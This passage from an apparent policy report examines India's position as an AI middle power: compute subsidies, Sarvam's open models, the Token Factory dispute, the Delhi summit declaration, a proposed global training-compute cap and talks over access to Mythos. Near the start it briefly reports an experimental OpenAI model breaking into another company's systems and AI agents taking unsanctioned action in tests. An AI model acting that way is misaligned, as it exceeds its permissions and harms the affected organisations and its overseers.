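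The paper bases this on earlier disasters. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board and new international rules for banks. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which hackers locked computers and demanded a ransom, governments strengthened their cybersecurity agencies. The response to COVID-19 was much less coordinated. The paper concludes that governments respond best when they already have the institutions, expertise and monitoring they need.

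They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and give AI safety institutes emergency powers that take effect under set conditions. Middle powers could do much of this without American or Chinese permission. The recommendations also include ways to shut down or repair dangerous models quickly, which would work on closed models but not on private copies of an open one.

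A few famous cases cannot show how often a crisis leads to good rules, and the authors accept that many crises do not. In summer 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into another company's systems, and the UK's institute recorded AI agents taking unsanctioned action during tests. These incidents had little visible effect on American policy towards global rules, and Trump was still rejecting global regulation in November. Neither incident was a disaster, so they do not disprove the theory, but they suggest that warnings alone will not be enough.

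A crisis might also push governments further apart. When American officials became worried about Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, they barred foreigners from using it. After a much worse event, Washington and Beijing might also restrict access first. Middle powers would then have to rely on companies to learn what had happened, and in half of the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, companies have no domestic duty to tell them.

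## India's models, computing power and money

India meets the first premise, but only for some uses. Its government subsidises computing for companies that build AI models, and the best known of them, Sarvam AI, has published a general-purpose model that anyone may download, alter and sell. The model is strongest in Indian languages. It is much smaller than the leading Chinese open models, and in November 2026 Sarvam also began selling access to several of those models.

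### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.2 billion). The Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* compares this with the $91 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in 2025, which is equivalent to the mission's whole budget about every five days.

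The mission also pays for datasets, training courses, start-up finance and work on safety, but its largest expense is computing power. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) cites an estimate by Bharath Reddy of Takshashila, an Indian policy research centre, that computing subsidies take more than 40 per cent of the money.

The government buys little of the hardware itself. Private companies bid to supply GPUs, the chips that handle most AI computation, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of approved users' charges. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), the lowest bids averaged nearly ₹115 per chip per hour after three rounds. Sahdev puts the subsidised price at about ₹65, less than a dollar, and the number of chips at more than 38,000.

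India has had trouble using all its GPUs. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October. The government is therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell computing time to customers abroad at commercial rates. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it will buy five years of computing time from the winners and pass it on to users as they apply. This protects the suppliers, but taxpayers will bear the loss if the chips stand idle or go out of date.

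Some people who want the chips still struggle to get them. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October. Sixteen approvals for companies and groups building foundation models, the large models on which others build applications, accounted for about 83 per cent of the ₹12.75 billion in committed subsidies. Researchers, students and fellows together received 0.8 per cent, and some researchers got ₹18 each.

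By August 2026, the government had selected 20 proposals for foundation models. Eight were for small language models and twelve were for large multimodal models, which work with more than one kind of material, such as text, images and sound. The government had also approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and authorised 9.318 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

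### How much computing that is

An Nvidia H100, the most common chip in the mission's first round, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at best. Training runs usually achieve around 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. If every sanctioned hour ran on an H100 at that speed, the total would be:

9.318 × 10<sup>6</sup> hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

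That is roughly an eighth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that California's SB 53 sets as the threshold for a frontier model. That threshold applies to a single model, whereas the Indian total covers all 237 projects. The total also counts every hour granted as used for training, although many projects will need some of those hours for experiments or for running finished models. Other chips in the programme are faster or slower than the H100.

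The official number of hours may be far too low. It would keep 38,000 chips busy for only about ten days. ThePrint's figure for subsidies, ₹12.75 billion, would also come to almost ₹1,400 for each sanctioned hour, about ten times the lowest bid for an H100, which was around ₹140. ThePrint's figure is later and covers more approvals, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If the subsidy were 40 per cent of the bid price, ₹12.75 billion would cover about 230 million H100 hours, or 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

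Sarvam AI's largest finished model gives a firmer idea of what India has trained. The company's *Sarvam-105B* describes it as having about 105 billion parameters and being trained on 12 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb used above for the Swiss model Apertus, six times parameters times tokens, gives at most 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for the main phase of training. The true figure is well below that, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it used a tenth, the figure would be 7.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

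| Training run or threshold | Operations |
|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B, if a tenth of its parameters are active | 7.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Apertus, larger version | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Sarvam 105B, upper limit | 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| All the mission's sanctioned hours, by the official count | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Frontier model under SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> |

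So by the computing test India is comfortably a middle power, whichever count of hours is right. Sarvam is now working on a trillion-parameter model with the mission's support. Even if every parameter were active and the company used another 12 trillion tokens, training would take about 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, still below California's threshold.

### Sarvam's language models

Sarvam, like Ukraine, began by adapting other people's models. NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* describes a model from May 2025 that Sarvam built on Mistral Small, an open French model. Sarvam also trained Google's Gemma 3 to translate the 22 scheduled languages listed in India's constitution. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* reports that the resulting model translates long, structured documents in 15 of these languages and single paragraphs in all 22.

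The company then trained two models from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It introduced them at the Delhi summit in February 2026 and published the weights in March. CIOL's *Sarvam launches open weight AI models built for multilingual India* reports that the company used the mission's chips, a data centre run by the Indian firm Yotta and technical help from Nvidia.

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models. An Indian cloud company can offer Sarvam 105B to government ministries without asking Sarvam, but would need Mistral's agreement to offer them Large 4. Sarvam AI calls this an open-source release, though the download consists of the model weights.

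Sarvam designed its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, for all 22 scheduled languages and the 12 scripts they use. Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026) says this makes Indian text more efficient to process. But the company's documentation for the hosted 105B model lists only English and the ten most-spoken Indian languages, including when they are typed in Roman letters or mixed with English, as they often are on phones.

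Sarvam AI reports in *Sarvam-105B-FP8* that the model is the best of its size across the 22 languages and wins 90 per cent of head-to-head comparisons on Indian-language tests. These are Sarvam's own results, and a model's win rate depends heavily on which models it is compared with.

Comparisons with Chinese models make Sarvam's 105B model look more competitive than it is, because better models have come out since. Open Source For You reports that it competed with Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and beat DeepSeek R1 on a test of completing tasks with software tools, but R1 was already more than a year old in March. In April, no Indian model was among the top ten open-weight models in an independent ranking by Artificial Analysis. The leader by November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has nearly 30 times as many parameters as Sarvam's model.

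An Indian official gave a much more optimistic estimate that month. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) quotes the official as saying that some domestic models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models. The article cites no test for this. On Artificial Analysis's October index, 80 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's score would be 46, the same as the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's best open model. It is very unlikely that India had a model that good. The official may have meant a narrower test, such as one in Indian languages, where the claim would be easier to believe.

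### Speech, video and other models

Speech may matter more in India than written text. Hundreds of millions of Indians still use basic phones, and Vivek Raghavan, one of Sarvam's founders, says about 57 per cent of people prefer to use AI in their own language. PIB, the government's press office, lists a Sarvam model that turns speech into text in all 22 scheduled languages and works with poor phone audio. Another reads text aloud in 11 languages. A farmer who phones a helpline needs both, and neither has to match frontier models in mathematics.

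BharatGen, a government-funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has released several multilingual models. Gnani.AI has launched a model that answers speech with speech. Soket has released EKA-1, and ZenteiQ has released two small models, Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B. Business Standard reports that other selected companies, including the IT firm Tech Mahindra, are working to release theirs over the next 12 to 15 months.

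Avataar's Varya, launched in June, makes and edits video. The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026) reports that Varya has 14 billion parameters and produces 211 seconds of video for ₹100, or about a dollar. The company says it generates video in 4 steps instead of 50 and is 27 times cheaper than leading models. If that is true, a small shopkeeper might choose Varya for its price alone.

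Public money does not guarantee that these models will be open. The selected companies keep the intellectual property in what they build, so publication depends on their choices and their contracts with the government. *Advancing Open Source AI in India* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a brief the mission helped to publish, cites the mission's July 2025 promise that the large language model it was sponsoring would be open source. The brief recommends a minimum standard for everything the public pays for, including the code, weights, test data and adequate documentation. It also recommends giving open projects priority for subsidised chips.

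### The Token Factory dispute

On 17 November 2026, Raghavan told a technology conference in Bengaluru that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence". He compared this to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth, and warned that the country could become a "digital colony". Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that on the same day Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service with mostly Chinese models, to businesses and developers.

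Token Factory runs models on chips in India and charges customers by the token. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists seven models on the service: Sarvam 105B, Google's Gemma 4, and five Chinese models (two from DeepSeek, two from Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro). Other reports mention an Alibaba model, which brings the total to eight, six of them Chinese.

The launch caused a backlash online, partly because Sarvam is "the poster child" for India's effort to build its own AI, as Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) puts it. In return for subsidised chips, Sarvam gave the government debentures, a form of debt, that were expected to turn into a stake of 1 to 2 per cent, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The government could therefore end up owning part of a business that makes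 money from Chinese models.

Sarvam's critics asked whether a company that takes public money to replace foreign models should then sell access to those same models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan call the question legitimate but blame government policy more than the company. They argue that India has concentrated its support on a few model builders and neglected the rest of the industry, including the firms that would keep AI services secure.

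Pratyush Kumar, another Sarvam founder, replied that the company had used the subsidised chips to train its 105B model and bought the chips for Token Factory privately. He added that Indians use a few trillion tokens a day and import most of them. On 25 November, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, said the government had found no misuse of its support. webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies "also require a revenue model" and that the government itself uses open-weight models to keep data in the country.

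Krishnan said the finding was based on what Sarvam had told the ministry and on people's experience of the service, so it isn't an audit. Even a careful audit of the chips would settle only part of the dispute, because the engineers who learned to train a large model with public support can also use that knowledge to run Chinese ones. Most governments that subsidise an industry hope its skills will spread in this way.

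Token Factory also addresses half of Raghavan's complaint. A bank that uses Kimi K3.1 Pro through Sarvam doesn't send its customers' data to China or the United States, but it still imports the intelligence. Keeping data in India doesn't make it safe. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminals charge around $1,000 per terabyte for prompts and answers taken from companies that run AI models, and that some of this material reveals the network addresses of banks' core systems.

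### What the dispute means for leverage

In the bargaining example, it did not matter who had built a state's fallback. India now has a real case of this, because a firm in Mumbai that fears losing access to an American model can switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro on Indian servers. Token Factory accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so the firm may only have to change an address and a model name in its software, although it should still test the answers. Being able to switch more easily strengthens the firm's position when it negotiates with an American supplier.

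Most of this bargaining power comes from Moonshot's model and Sarvam's ability to run it. Sarvam 105B adds to it mainly where customers cannot use a Chinese model or need better Indian-language text. This weakens the claim that middle powers gain leverage by building open models, but it supports the Tony Blair Institute's advice to invest in the people and services around foreign models. The leverage is also limited to price and terms, and Token Factory gives neither Moonshot nor OpenAI a reason to test its next model differently.

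Both China and the United States could disrupt this arrangement. China's draft export controls would not affect the copies of Chinese models India already has, but could restrict future versions. In July, American officials were considering penalties for companies that host Chinese models. If they extended these to foreign hosts, Sarvam would be vulnerable because it depends on American chips. NVIDIA's *Global Public Sector* describes Sarvam's use of Nvidia's chips, networking, datasets and software. The United States could not easily switch off chips already in Indian data centres, but it could stop India from replacing them.

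The Indian government may also narrow the choice of fallback models. In early November, officials said it was likely to push defence, aerospace and other critical sectors towards Indian models, and that it might tell central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. Sarvam 105B would then be a much more important fallback, because those departments could not use Kimi. They might also get worse tools. A defence agency looking for flaws in its own software would lose much capability with a weaker model, so an exception for that work would be sensible.

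### Proposals for more money

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the June cut-off strengthened the case for spending more. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports a proposal for a fund of ₹500 billion a year, about $5 billion. Each year's funding would be nearly five times the mission's whole five-year budget. There are also reports of a smaller fund of ₹20,000 crore, about $2 billion. Others wanted India to rely on open-source and Chinese models, which would cost far less. The government asked Washington for an assurance against sudden cut-offs (ANI, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026).

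India could already afford the computing for one model at the Californian threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The run would take about 69 million hours on H100s. At the bid price of ₹140 an hour, it would cost ₹9.7 billion, or around $100 million, less than a tenth of the mission's budget. Organising the run would be harder. To finish in three months, India would need about 32,000 closely linked H100s, but its subsidised chips are of several kinds and belong to 14 companies. Mistral, by contrast, trained Large 4 on its own chips.

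Crossing the threshold once wouldn't keep India near the frontier, so an annual fund would work better than a single large grant. The smaller fund might be enough for a team like Moonshot's or DeepSeek's if India could find the people. However, distillation may explain part of those companies' success.

Private investors can cover some of the cost. By June, Sarvam had raised $234 million of a planned $300 million, at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The Indian IT company HCLTech led the round, and American venture funds took part. Raghavan wants the trillion-parameter model to handle coding, cybersecurity and the design of biological molecules, tasks he says small models cannot do. It would be about the size of Mistral Large 4. If it performed as well, India would have one of the best open models outside the United States and China, but businesses could still choose a better Chinese one.

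### The case for not chasing the frontier

Takshashila argues that India should use open models where they are good enough, develop applications for its own needs and spread them widely, rather than try to build everything itself. It expects a few companies to dominate frontier models because of the cost, and would consider it a good outcome if those companies came from several countries, "even if none of them is Indian".

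Its example is an app that helps a farmer identify a pest. A specialised model, trained on pictures of local crops and insects, recognises the pest, and a small language model lets the farmer ask about it aloud in her own language. A huge general-purpose model would be too expensive to use at scale, and American companies have little reason to build the app because farmers cannot pay much for it.

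Data is usually what is missing, since nobody has collected enough labelled pictures of Indian crop diseases. Sahdev therefore wants the mission to move money from chips to data. Computing gets cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it, and chips lose value quickly, but nobody abroad is likely to record India's less common languages. The argument is mostly convincing, especially while subsidised chips go unused. It is weaker for companies trying to keep up with the most advanced models, because falling prices help their competitors just as much and a model that arrives three years late has lost most of its value.

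Takshashila also thinks the government should make Indian models easier for developers to find and use, since many good open models from universities attract few users. Under its principle of "public money, public code", other Indian firms could build on any model or tool the government had paid for. A state that wanted a better pest app could then build on an earlier one.

Like the Tony Blair Institute's plan, this one offers economic value and some independence but no influence over frontier developers. It also leaves India relying on foreign companies for its best models. If those companies stopped publishing them, the pest app could still improve with better local data, but an Indian bank's defences against hackers would become outdated much faster.

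## India's diplomacy on AI governance

India can bring many governments together, and in February 2026 it persuaded both the United States and China to endorse a declaration on AI. But the declaration is voluntary and places no duties on frontier developers. An Indian strategist has proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train AI models, which would affect those developers directly, but his plan does not settle who would enforce it. In its talks with Washington this year, India has mainly sought reliable access to American models.

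### What India can offer or withhold

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, but it may have less power over the company than that rank suggests. The rank does not measure profit, and low incomes limit what Anthropic can charge there. The size of the market also did not protect India from the American order in June.

Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), in a report for the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, want India to use its market to negotiate "reciprocity and compliance" from foreign AI companies. Competition law already gives India one binding tool. Ravneet Kaur, who chairs the Competition Commission of India, said at the Delhi summit that the commission had examined search engines, mobile systems and online shopping. Its study of AI found similar dangers, such as customer lock-in and exclusive partnerships. The commission deals with how companies treat customers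 and rivals, so it could do little about a model that helps people build weapons.

India also has standing among developing countries, which it used at the 2023 G20 summit to move the discussion of AI towards development. Leading these countries is a different role from being a middle power. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute said in Delhi that "we went from global south to middle powers very quickly", although poorer countries have different needs. Mittal advises India to favour its role as a leader of developing countries and organise solidarity among them, so that others see India as more than a market.

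### Digital public infrastructure

India has exported what it calls digital public infrastructure, shared digital systems on which companies and public bodies build their own services. The best-known example is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which started in 2016. A shopper with an account at one bank can scan a vegetable seller's code with any approved app, enter a PIN and send money to the seller's account at another bank within seconds. The banks and apps compete for customers but follow the same technical rules, and each new bank makes the system more useful to everyone.

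Singapore linked its payment network to India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) in 2023, and Namibia and Peru agreed in 2024 to build similar systems with Indian help. India gained goodwill and some influence over how these countries design their payment systems.

Parts of this model carry over to AI quite well. India runs AI Kosh, a national collection of datasets and models, and Bhashini, a translation platform that many services can share. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) describes how Indian officials presented the country's subsidised chips as public infrastructure at the summit. Saurabh Garg, a speaker there, outlined Maitri, a proposed platform for sharing AI resources. A country that could not afford its own translation service might use one built on Bhashini.

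AI models themselves are less suited to the approach India took with its payment system, UPI. A payment costs almost nothing to process, while an AI model uses expensive chips every time it answers. A payment system that works today will probably still work in five years, but a better AI model replaces the current one within months. India could also make its banks follow common rules because it licenses them, but it has no such power over OpenAI or Moonshot. UPI gave Indians an alternative to foreign card networks but gave India no say in how Visa runs its business elsewhere, and an open AI model would have the same limitation.

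Kapoor also concluded from India's experience that once people in an enormous market adopt a shared system, the companies "with the deepest pockets" arrive to build on it. In payments, PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google Pay came to handle most UPI transactions. An open Indian-language dataset might likewise help Google more than a start-up in Pune.

### The Delhi declaration

The AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It followed summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and was the first in the series held in a developing country. Mahapatra (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit*, counts around 20 heads of state or government and delegations from more than 110 countries.

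When governments adopted the declaration on 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, but not South Africa or Nigeria.

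Diplomats had agreed on nearly all of the declaration's wording before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, is almost identical to the final text.

The declaration says little about open models. It states that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help AI systems spread and adapt to local needs, but it does not mention published weights. An application can be open source and still send every question to a closed American model, so a government could follow this sentence and remain as dependent on such models as before.

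Most of the declaration concerns access, skills and economic growth. It introduces or welcomes several joint initiatives, of which these are the main ones:

| Initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Copying successful uses of AI from other countries |
| Trusted AI Commons | Sharing technical tools, tests and good practice |
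| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Connecting researchers and pooling their capabilities |

All four are voluntary, and the document uses that word ten times in about two pages. The signatories only "take note of" three of them, which in diplomatic language does not commit them to support.

The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". It recognises the importance of security and mentions "industry-led voluntary measures" as a way to achieve it, but it does not cover biological weapons, loss of human control, testing before release or the reporting of serious incidents. On the third premise, the summit shows that India can get rival powers to sign the same text when the text requires almost nothing of them.

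The summit also produced separate commitments for organisations and governments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that one of them is to develop data, tests and expertise for evaluating AI in under-represented languages. This commitment is more specific than most of the declaration, and India is well placed to help with it.

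### Judgements of the summit

Supporters of the summit value its breadth and its attention to poorer countries. The South Centre is an organisation of developing countries, and its *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) credits India with drawing attention to the need to share AI resources more fairly. Mittal considers the declaration a step beyond the 2025 Paris summit's declaration, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. She also approves of the phrase "where appropriate" in the newer declaration, because it treats openness as a matter of degree.

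American participation can fairly be called progress, but it meant accepting an undemanding text. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, so the United States probably signed more for that reason than because it had changed its mind.

Mahapatra's assessment is more mixed. She sees in Delhi a "middle-power proposition" that governments can shape their own AI through public investment and partnerships without outspending American companies. But she says speakers discussed democratic AI mostly as access to computing and data, much less as a matter of rights. In her view, they also paid too little attention to electricity use, job losses and what people can do when an AI system wrongly excludes them from a service.

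The simplest criticism of the summit's declaration is in the headline of a 2026 Daily Sabah article, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*. The declaration also falls short of what some researchers had hoped for. Before the summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* called for it to help poorer countries adopt AI safely, but the final text covers adoption at length and barely addresses safety.

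Kapoor objects to openness itself, at least when governments use it mainly to promote adoption. In Digital Watch's transcript, she calls this "quite a dangerous frame" for developing countries, which could become testing grounds. Suppose a foreign company gives away a medical model that works badly in Marathi. Indian clinics try it on their patients, nurses report its mistakes, and local groups record the speech needed to correct them. The company then has a better product, and India has tested it with money and effort that might have gone to the clinics.

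Her warning also applies to closed models, since a company can learn even more from users when their questions pass through its own servers. With an open model, the clinics can at least keep the improved copy. But openness does not ensure that they are paid for their work or that the original model suits their patients. A government could require both in its contracts.

### Waslekar's "AI of Humanity Agreement"

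A more ambitious Indian plan appeared before the summit. In *India's AI Gambit* (2025), Sundeep Waslekar, the think tank's president, argues that India should lead developing countries in proposing a three-part "AI of Humanity Agreement". He thinks India has concentrated on useful applications while the leading powers decide where AI is going.

The first is a worldwide cap of 10<sup>28</sup> operations for training a model. It would initially last ten years, with reviews every five. The cap is 100 times California's threshold for a frontier model. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model would use less than 1 per cent of the cap, even by the generous estimate given earlier.

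India would therefore have plenty of room to grow. Waslekar and colleagues estimate how many advanced chips three countries had in late 2025. If every chip matched an Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed, and all of a country's chips worked on one model, reaching the cap would take:

| Country | Chips | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | 11 months |
| China | 110,000 | 7 years |
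| India | 38,000 | 21 years |

The counts are rough, and companies have bought many more chips since. But the counts show that American developers would reach the limit long before Indian ones, which is why the proposal appeals to India.

The cap might still come too late to prevent much. If the largest training run today used 10<sup>27</sup> operations and such runs grew fourfold each year, developers would reach the cap in about 20 months. Until then, they could train models with up to ten times as much computation as today's largest. Better training methods would also let them build more capable models within the same limit, so the cap would protect people less each year unless a review lowered it.

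Waslekar would also limit inference, the computing a finished model does to answer requests, to 10<sup>21</sup> operations, but he does not specify whether this means per answer, per second or per day. By the usual estimate of two operations per active parameter, Mistral Large 4 needs about 10<sup>11</sup> operations for each token, so the limit would allow ten billion tokens. That is more than almost anyone needs for one answer, but as a daily limit for all of India, which uses a few trillion tokens a day, it would be hundreds of times too low.

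The second part is a shared laboratory, the Global AI Accelerator, for research in science, health and climate. Waslekar compares it to ITER, the international nuclear fusion project in France. ITER's members include India, the United States and China, which shows that rivals can share a laboratory. But the project is many years behind schedule, and a lab with the same delays would be of little use in AI. The proposal also leaves open who would pay and whether the lab would publish its models.

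The third part is a set of regional training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa, which would teach AI skills to people from developing countries. This is the easiest part to carry out because it needs no permission from the United States or China. The three governments could start next year and would still have the centres if the rest of the agreement failed.

None of the three parts relies on open models. The cap fits the fourth premise well because it limits training and so would treat open and closed models alike. The plan also shows that a middle power can propose rules for frontier developers without building its own model, but it has no way to make the United States and China agree.

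Waslekar hopes that both governments will be receptive because they are wary of a few corporations becoming too powerful. The June order suggests that Washington is indeed wary. But the American government restricted Anthropic through its own export controls, without needing to accept a limit shared with China.

### Who would enforce the cap

Waslekar calls for expert validation and "rigorous audit protocols", but names no auditor and no penalty. Under the cap, all countries would follow the same rule. He describes the plan as the reverse of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons while the others gave them up. India considers that treaty discriminatory and never joined it.

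This would be fairer but harder to enforce. Nuclear inspectors mostly check countries that have promised not to build weapons. Inspectors of the AI cap would have to spend most of their time in American and Chinese data centres, because hardly anyone else could break it. If an inspector found a violation in Texas, only the American government could punish the company.

Such a high cap would make inspection easier. To finish a run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations in three months, a developer would need about 3.2 million H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. Hiding that many chips, or the power stations they need, would be difficult. A lower cap would do more to prevent dangerous models, but inspectors would have to watch many more data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further than Waslekar and proposes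 halting the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until it can proceed safely. This would require much closer inspection than Waslekar's cap.

Governments could also enforce the cap by withholding chips from developers that broke it. Waslekar proposes a core group of India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Only South Korea among them makes a component that AI companies could not easily replace, high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan would have to join for the threat to be serious, and all three depend on the United States for their security. South Africa's absence from the Delhi declaration suggests that India cannot count on support even from the core group.

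The later report by Waslekar and colleagues recommends steps that India could take alone: a national AI council under the prime minister, a unit to watch for extreme threats, and a national security report on every model that India builds or imports. It does not repeat the cap among its main recommendations.

### The talks over Mythos

India's attempts to get Anthropic's Mythos model for its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, tested its leverage in practice. India was a large customer that already used substitutes, and it wanted a model that the US government controlled.

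A few Indian organisations already had an early version of Mythos. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported on 8 June that they would use it to look for security flaws, but did not name the organisations. Four days later, the American order barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, raised the matter in Washington later that month. He told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, that American officials had assured India that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Krishnan described this as a spoken understanding, and it did not promise that the United States would provide access in the first place.

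On 13 July, Krishnan said that India was still negotiating with American officials and Anthropic over access to Mythos. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that CERT-In had meanwhile set up a "war room" where other AI models searched software for flaws. Krishnan called this a dry run for Mythos. According to the article, these models have 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities.

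That figure is doubtful. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that, ten days earlier, Krishnan had said existing models could do 60 to 70 per cent of the testing. A model might complete two thirds of the checks and still miss the flaws that a skilled attacker would use. Neither article names the substitutes, so they may not have been open models.

The substitutes were still worth having. In the earlier bargaining example, access to a frontier model was worth 100 a year. If the substitutes were worth 65 a year, India would have lost about 11 over the 16 weeks between Krishnan's statement and the news that CERT-In had access, compared with about 31 if it had waited without them.

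On 3 November, ministry sources confirmed that CERT-In had access to Mythos 5. The EU's cybersecurity agency had been testing the model since at least early September (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). India got the access it wanted, but probably later than the EU.

It is hard to tell whether the substitutes helped India's case. They did not obviously speed up the talks, and the American side had its own reasons to share the model with countries it trusted. The talks were about access and reliability, and nothing in Krishnan's public account suggests that India sought a say in how Anthropic trains or tests its models. This fits the pattern that counts against the third premise, in which a government uses whatever leverage it has to get a better deal for itself.

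CERT-In is now using Mythos cautiously. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the agency will send material to the model slowly, so that the cure is not "worse than the problem". An agency that asks a foreign company's model to examine its software may show that company where the software is weak. A less capable open model on Indian servers avoids this risk, so CERT-In has reason to keep its substitutes for Mythos.

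### India's own rules

The IT ministry published India's AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. According to Waslekar and colleagues, the guidelines cover dangers including malicious use, discrimination, loss of control and threats to national security. They recommend basing a company's responsibility on what it does, how risky the system is and whether it took proper care. They also propose a national system for reporting harm from AI. The guidelines address severe risks more directly than the Delhi declaration does, but they rely mainly on voluntary measures.

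The government has since become more interested in binding rules. On 8 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month and called safety its "most important point". Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) also mentions deepfakes as a major concern. Two weeks later, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now justified a law. Only months earlier, the government had said that a law across all sectors was unnecessary (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

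On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay of the consultation paper to recent advances in AI. Waiting may produce better rules, but AI development is unlikely to slow down in the meantime.

Industry regulators are moving faster. In late October, the telecoms regulator proposed that network operators set up AI safety committees and report serious incidents. Ministry sources welcomed such rules because strict rules from the ministry would affect every industry, according to a PTI news agency report carried by Free Press Journal. This approach works with open models because a phone company can report a failure regardless of who built the model. But it would not require Anthropic or Moonshot to test a new model before release.

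Some of the stricter proposals would be awkward for India, which relies on open models. Waslekar and colleagues suggest treating AI capable of "manipulating large-scale cyber security" as totally unacceptable. Read strictly, that could rule out both Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Sarvam sells to Indian businesses, and Mythos, which CERT-In spent months trying to get. They also propose security reports, which India could demand from Sarvam for each model it hosts, but not from a student who downloads the same weights at home.

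### Whether India can be a bridge

Waslekar believes India is "uniquely positioned" to connect the leading AI powers with developing countries. Tran's idea of a go-between, discussed earlier, also depends on a country that both sides trust. India has grown closer to Washington this year, which may make that trust harder to keep.

Krishnan received the American assurance while leading India's delegation to a summit of Pax Silica, which, according to Seth, aims to build AI supply chains without China. *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary in the talks, favours releasing advanced models gradually to trusted partners. A partner that wants the next model has a reason not to campaign for a cap on American training runs, because doing so would annoy the American government.

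India's relations with China are more distant. Mittal notes that the Indian government restricted DeepSeek's services because they stored data in China, though officials viewed the published model more favourably. Beijing might welcome India's support for open models but doubt that India would be a neutral inspector of Chinese data centres.

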